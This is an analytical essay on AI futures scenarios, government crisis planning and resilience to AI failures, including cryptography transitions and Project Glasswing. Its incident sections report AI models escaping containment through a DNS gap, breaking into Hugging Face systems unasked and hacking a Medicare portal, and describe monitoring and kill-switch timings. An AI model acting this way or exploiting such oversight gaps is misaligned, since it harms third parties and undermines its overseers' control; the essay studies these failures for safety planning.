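The low end of the scenarios may already be out of date. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights", but less than six months after the office published that description, AI models had found the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced. The two scenarios may not be quite wrong, because they allow for AI to do very well in fields where people can check an answer, such as cryptography. But planners who treat Slow Burn as the cautious extreme could easily prepare for too little change.

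Mengesha and colleagues criticise the set for exploring possible worlds without working out what capabilities the government would need in them. They accept that this exploration may be a necessary first step.

### One detailed story

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, whereas the British scenarios are not meant as predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, month by month, as the company automates programming and then AI research while racing a Chinese rival. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, called the story its "best guess", based on trends, war games and expert advice.

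Lifland and Kokotajlo use their AI 2027 scenario to measure the speed of events. They write down a detailed course for the future, wait, and then check whether the world is roughly following it and how fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) raised this estimate to 70–90%. At 75%, an event that the scenario puts a year away would take 16 months.

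This is a good use of a detailed story, because a vague one can't be proved wrong. But a single figure for how fast events are moving relative to the story hides other kinds of error. In the story, the Chinese government is merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and giving them priority for computing power, but the authors say that this does not seem to have happened. They call their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error. A planner who corrected only for speed would still expect China to centralise its AI projects, just a few months later than in the story.

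Grading also involves judgement. On the blog Second Thoughts, critics and authors discussed one measure, on which AI's boost to software work had grown at 17% of the pace the story predicted. One of the graders replied that the figure was low mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of how useful AI was when the story began, rather than because progress since then had been slow.

The August update includes a simple model for predicting when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers. If AI makes programmers $U$ times as fast today, $U-1$ doubles every $d$ months, and replacement comes at a speed-up of $U^*$, then the wait is

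$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20, which together give a wait of 21 months. A survey of Anthropic's own staff put the present speed-up at 4, which would cut the wait to 13 months. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Even 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months. Two other methods gave about the same date as Kokotajlo's estimates, which gives Kokotajlo some confidence. But the three authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

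Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their estimates earlier again. Sarma and colleagues see such revisions as healthy and say that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little operationally. That claim is hard to reconcile with the three years Northmoor needs to build a power line, or with their own warning that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if AGI comes soon.

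When the story came out, Lifland's own median forecast for a superhuman programmer was 2030, years later than in the story. Readers can easily miss a qualification like this in such a detailed story. Since August, Lifland and his coauthors have also stated that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A government needs such a forecast to decide whether to slow AI down, but to plan for what will happen, it must also estimate how likely a slowdown is.

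### From scenarios to government capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues criticise Britain's national risk assessment for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials think less likely than once in 100,000 years. A new danger from AI could fall outside both limits. They propose that a government instead work out what it must be able to do in many different crises, without ranking the crises by likelihood. This approach borrows from Robust Decision Making and defence planning.

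The paper's scenario library covers four classes of threat: people losing control of AI, somebody using AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The scenarios in each class are built from three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether the ability to cause it is widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, so there should be eight scenarios per class and 32 in total. The paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations seem to be missing.

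Choosing scenarios that cover different answers to a fixed set of questions guards against the common tendency to concentrate on one kind of threat. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that American officials once used to plan for national emergencies involved terrorism. But when several AI scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, Mengesha and colleagues preferred the more severe, so their library leans towards severe scenarios.

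Next they listed 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For a scenario such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers, raters ask whether the response needs the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well the capability would work and how much it would harm others, each on a three-point scale.

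A government can apply different decision rules to these ratings. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions:

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The response needs it, it works at least partly, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do-no-harm | It works at least partly and costs only money and effort |
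| Load-bearing | It works at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, counting only threats to human survival |

Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with getting government institutions to act and working with other countries at or near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, getting institutions to act met the conditions in only one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while cutting off a deployed system ranked first, meeting them in nine (32%).

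Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this pattern holds, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. That would be very useful, but the rules overlap so much that they are bound to agree somewhat. A capability that works only partly can pass four of the five. Any capability that passes do-no-harm in a scenario also passes no-regret there, and any that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing. The one rule that requires a decisive effect gives a different result, so the government still has to choose between coordination that helps a little in many crises and containment that could end a few.

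The ratings also cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities, because the team lacked time for more, and at most two people rated each. Mengesha and colleagues say they do not hold strongly to the results. They also acknowledge that the results depend on which scenarios the team included, because every scenario counts equally.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated indispensable. If better ratings confirm this, a gap in any one of the 12 would defeat the response. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of working, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them worked. Coordination alone would then achieve little in those scenarios, however well it ranked overall. The paper first recommends that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and check which contacts in companies and allied governments they could call on. These steps are still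 sensible because they cost so little. The method includes no triggers for deciding when a government should pay for the expensive capabilities.

### Have AI scenarios changed a decision?

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This shows that officials find them useful, but not that a minister chose a different policy because of them, or that the policy worked better as a result. Mengesha and colleagues have demonstrated a method that no government has yet used.

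J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Any influence the story had on policy was not necessarily good. Sarma and colleagues warn that optimistic AI forecasts may accelerate development, and a vivid account of a race with China could encourage officials to race.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI policies made with and without scenarios. Britain could run one fairly cheaply, because the office already holds workshops for departments. The office could ask each policy team to record its plan and budget, then randomly give half the teams the five scenarios and the other half the best available forecasts, with equal time to discuss them. Within a year it would know whether the scenarios had led teams to change their plans more often. By 2030 it could also check which group's plans had suited the scenario that occurred, though one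 outcome would be little evidence of how the plans would have done in the other four.

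## Resilience to failures of AI systems

The British scenarios describe AI failures that might happen by 2030, but several had already happened by the end of 2026. OpenAI has published a good deal about its own failures, in enough detail to judge roughly how well it responds, monitors, learns and anticipates, which are Hollnagel's four potentials.

### Stopping a model

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

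OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it isolated its research systems more thoroughly and attacked them to look for gaps. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a rule for the most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

On 20 September another model got out by a different route. During a training task that involved searching, it sent a question to an outside chatbot through a gap in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused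 training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

Monitoring caught the escape even though the August work had either missed the DNS gap or not reached that part of the system. Resilience engineers hope monitoring will do this, since it can work when nobody has foreseen the route. The response was much less impressive. If the alert was of the most serious kind, as unauthorised internet access presumably is, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed. Part of the delay may have been technical, because the kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

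OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the shared computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models' output stops too. Knight Capital's trading program lacked a stop of this kind. However, a fault in Control Room can interrupt harmless research.

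The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear it. A model could run for an hour before the decision, so the halt would take up about 1% of the total time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which may be a more important change. But if a company ran 10,000 jobs a day and its monitors raised a false alarm on one in a thousand, automatic stops would interrupt ten harmless jobs every day, and researchers would soon want a less sensitive setting.

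This capacity uses a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and both pauses delayed research. A pause after an incident requires managers who are willing to lose the time, but unlike an if-then commitment, it doesn't require a threshold agreed in advance. A pause also works only if the model is on the company's own computers, so Control Room can't stop a stolen copy.

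### Finding out and telling others

OpenAI took much longer to notice a breach in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Somebody at OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to access one Australian health agency's private data, the agent hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

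| What was happening | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| OpenAI's email had arrived but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs. It then emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on the Tuesday, after a weekend.

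The files contained aggregated statistics, not individual medical records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor but the delay "utterly unacceptable". The delay also left the agency without warning for 83 days, during which anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it, since the agent had not needed an account or a password.

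In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator and "significant penalties".

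If the law had required companies to report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, which would have cut the delay from 83 days to 57. Most of the delay came before discovery, and no reporting deadline can shorten that part. A deadline that starts at discovery might also discourage companies from looking for problems, unless the law requires them to monitor. Governments also need someone to read incoming reports at weekends.

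The three incidents suggest that OpenAI's monitoring improved. It discovered the June breach weeks later by searching old records. In July, a service that the agents were misusing crashed, and OpenAI began a security response the next day. In September, its monitors detected the third incident within 15 minutes. But these are only the incidents OpenAI found, and its monitors may have missed other escapes. AI models are also becoming harder to monitor.

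Other companies can learn from OpenAI's published incident reports by checking whether they have the same gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. The total is a poor measure of the company's safety, since an honest company, like an honest airline, may report more errors than a secretive one. Australia's review is less useful for learning because the government published the recommendations without the findings behind them.

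To anticipate failures, OpenAI relies partly on its strongest models, which continually try to break out of its research systems. This resembles chaos engineering, and it too misses attacks that nobody has tried. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company also thinks it should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that standard "aspirational".

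### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Testing agents one at a time may not reveal a problem that a company faces when it runs many of them together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and a program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases.

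In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers, who each wrote one part and could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models.

Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than Mythos Preview working alone, which meant 16 or 17 more deaths among the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For the weaker models, it was about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

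Another task was to build a program that recommended 50 news articles out of 90, about half of them false, while attracting as many views as possible. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company that had tested its teams only on news would have had no warning about sepsis. (The news targets were rather artificial. The program was supposed to keep false articles to 5%, but with only about 45 accurate ones available, any list of 50 must be about 10% false.)

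Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who leave an emergency to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that patients were being harmed, or to fix the problem when they noticed it.

The effect has to be strong to make a team worse than one agent. Suppose a lone agent fixes a problem 70% of the time. Eight agents that each had an independent 70% chance of acting would almost certainly fix it. For the team to do worse than the lone agent, each member's chance of acting must fall below 14% ($1-0.3^{1/8}\approx0.14$). A smaller drop could be enough if the agents tend to overlook the same things, which is likely when they all run on one model.

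Several obvious remedies were unreliable. On the sepsis task, a group chat helped some models, but having programmers review one another's code did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The gap also remained when every programmer was made responsible for the safety of the whole, and when programmers were told to pass concerns to the manager.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked much better, and it worked best when the manager also started by writing a document saying what a safe system had to do. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams of every model up to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. A similar arrangement with an independent ethics lead also helped teams of Opus 4.1 write more ethical consulting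 proposals. Eastholme's managers similarly assigned the corridor rounds to a named nurse.

The explanation is less well supported than the remedy. Across the five models, a lone agent's sepsis score was about 24 points higher than a team's. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix reduced the difference to 4 points. However, an AI model recorded those behaviours from the transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence, but a high death toll might still have affected what it counted as discovering harm. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

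The researchers also took the lone agent's choice as their standard without showing that it balanced lives and money correctly. This hardly matters for sepsis, because on the task's own figures, treating all 100 patients would cost $350,000 more than treating none, or $12,500 per life saved. A bigger limitation is that all the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. A safety lead running on the same model as its colleagues may also share their blind spots.

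### Can society adapt in time?

Even a careful company can't control what other developers release, so some researchers want schools, hospitals, banks and governments to become better at withstanding AI that others have built or misused.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slower than models improve, and that this leaves time to reform institutions.

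In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems exist and who has them gets harder as more developers can build them, and also blocks good uses. They therefore want society to reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread. They say people can avoid the harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. Against AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, for example, police could deter the attackers, software firms could fix security flaws, and hospitals could keep backups and paper forms.

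Expected harm is roughly the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage if it does. Three mediocre measures that each halved one of these factors would together remove 87.5% of the expected harm. This is a strong argument for resilience against ordinary crime and accidents, where society can absorb a few losses and improve its defences after each.

Resilience works less well if the damage is very fast or permanent. If an engineered virus spread unchecked and its cases doubled every five days, they would increase about a million-fold in 100 days. A vaccine that took 100 days to develop would arrive too late for most people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that would let small groups cause destruction that civilisation could not survive. People who worry about such harms therefore want limits on the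 technology itself.

Supporters of resilience can reply that much of it is prepared in advance. Better ventilation and stocks of masks slow a virus from the first day, whoever made it. They also doubt that limits would hold. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that confining powerful AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure. These replies are good ones for a virus that spreads slowly enough for such measures to matter, but they don't help much if an AI system escapes human control and resists being switched off.

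The claim about speed is the more doubtful part of the argument. A hospital must buy an AI system, train its staff and change its routines before it benefits, which takes years. An attacker or a misbehaving agent can skip these steps. Medicare's portal was vulnerable to OpenAI's agent whether or not Services Australia had adopted any AI. Slow adoption therefore delays the benefits of AI and the defences, but not necessarily the attacks.

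Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI is improving fastest, and more open-ended tasks. Hacking is mostly easy to check, because an attacker can tell at once whether an attack worked, while reforming a health service's IT department is open-ended. This gap supports their view that resilience needs more attention, but it weakens the view that there will be enough time to build it.

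### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders more time in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly reserves its strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defence.

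In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called such a period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when the leading developer reaches a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. The buffer is useful only if people act during it. For each flaw, somebody has to find it, the software's maker has to write a fix, and every user has to install the fix.

Installing the fix, the last step in correcting a software flaw, is often the slowest. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack exploited that flaw 59 days later and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other health services, according to the National Audit Office. Some of those trusts had not used this buffer to install the fix.

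Glasswing gave defenders a head start of at most ten weeks over general users. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. The new model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the release did not give attackers everything the defenders had. The safeguards may therefore have protected the public more than the head start did.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This matters for the programme's purpose because defenders mainly need to find flaws before attackers do. Skill at exploiting them helps defenders decide which to fix first, but it also helps an attacker turn a published fix into a working attack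 on anyone who hasn't installed it.

A fair test of Glasswing would count the serious flaws that its members fixed, estimate how many they would have found without the model, and check how many users had installed the fixes before similar models became available. A list of discovered flaws would not show whether they were fixed or whether users installed the fixes. The head start would not protect computers that still had a serious flaw when attackers got comparable tools.

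### A defence built for quantum computers

The move to new cryptography gave defenders years instead of weeks to prepare. Its planners were preparing for quantum computers, but the replacement standards were also ready when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in older methods, and the weaknesses did not affect the new standards.

This was partly a result of how the planners had chosen to deal with the quantum threat. Most public-key cryptography in use relies on one of two problems, factoring large numbers or a relative of it called the discrete logarithm. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method that solves both. Longer keys would not have helped much, so designers had to start from different mathematics. Several of the new methods hide a secret list of numbers $s$ in equations of the form

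$$b = As + e \pmod q$$

where everyone can see $A$ and $b$, and $e$ is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find $s$ with school algebra. With them, nobody knows an efficient way to do it, even on a quantum computer.

An organisation that has made this change no longer depends on the old problems, so it is unaffected whether a quantum computer or an AI model breaks them. Other preparations for quantum computers would not have helped against an AI model. Trying to slow down foreign quantum laboratories, for example, would have gained a government nothing in December 2026. Britain's stock of influenza drugs had the same limitation when Covid-19 arrived.

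Planners could have given some weight to this wider benefit beforehand. In the simple bet described earlier, with a 5% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer, spending $7.1 billion on new cryptography was worthwhile only if the loss would exceed $142 billion. Suppose there was also an independent 10% chance that somebody would find another way to break the old methods but not the new ones. The combined chance would be 14.5%, and the required loss would fall to about $49 billion. The extra protection is most valuable to people who doubt the quantum threat, since for someone who put that risk at 28%, the required loss would fall only from $25 billion to $20 billion.

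Luck also played a part, because AI models could have found a weakness in the new mathematics first. Human mathematicians found one in 2022, when they broke SIKE, a candidate for standardisation, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Otto reported that Anthropic had made partial progress against two of the new standards, which also suggests that the new mathematics could have weaknesses.

Running an old and a new encryption method together protects against an unexpected break in one of them, as long as the two don't fail together. If the old method has a 30% chance of being broken and the new one 20%, the chance of losing both is 6% when the risks are independent. But if whatever breaks the old method also raises the chance of breaking the new one to 50%, the chance of losing both rises to 15%. Stronger AI mathematicians could well have that effect. The American standards agency, NIST,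 took a similar precaution in 2025, when it chose a backup encryption method based on a different mathematical problem from the main one.

Outsiders can't yet judge how much harm the preparation prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use but, like the companies, saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the work does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. If the weaknesses never lead to a practical attack, the new cryptography will have prevented little harm from them.

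The replacement also protects only those who have installed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to the first half of 2027, so even the companies that found the weaknesses had not finished replacing the old methods. Most American agencies' deadlines are still years away. Preparation has so far given these agencies a tested replacement and a timetable, but they may need to move faster than the timetable requires.
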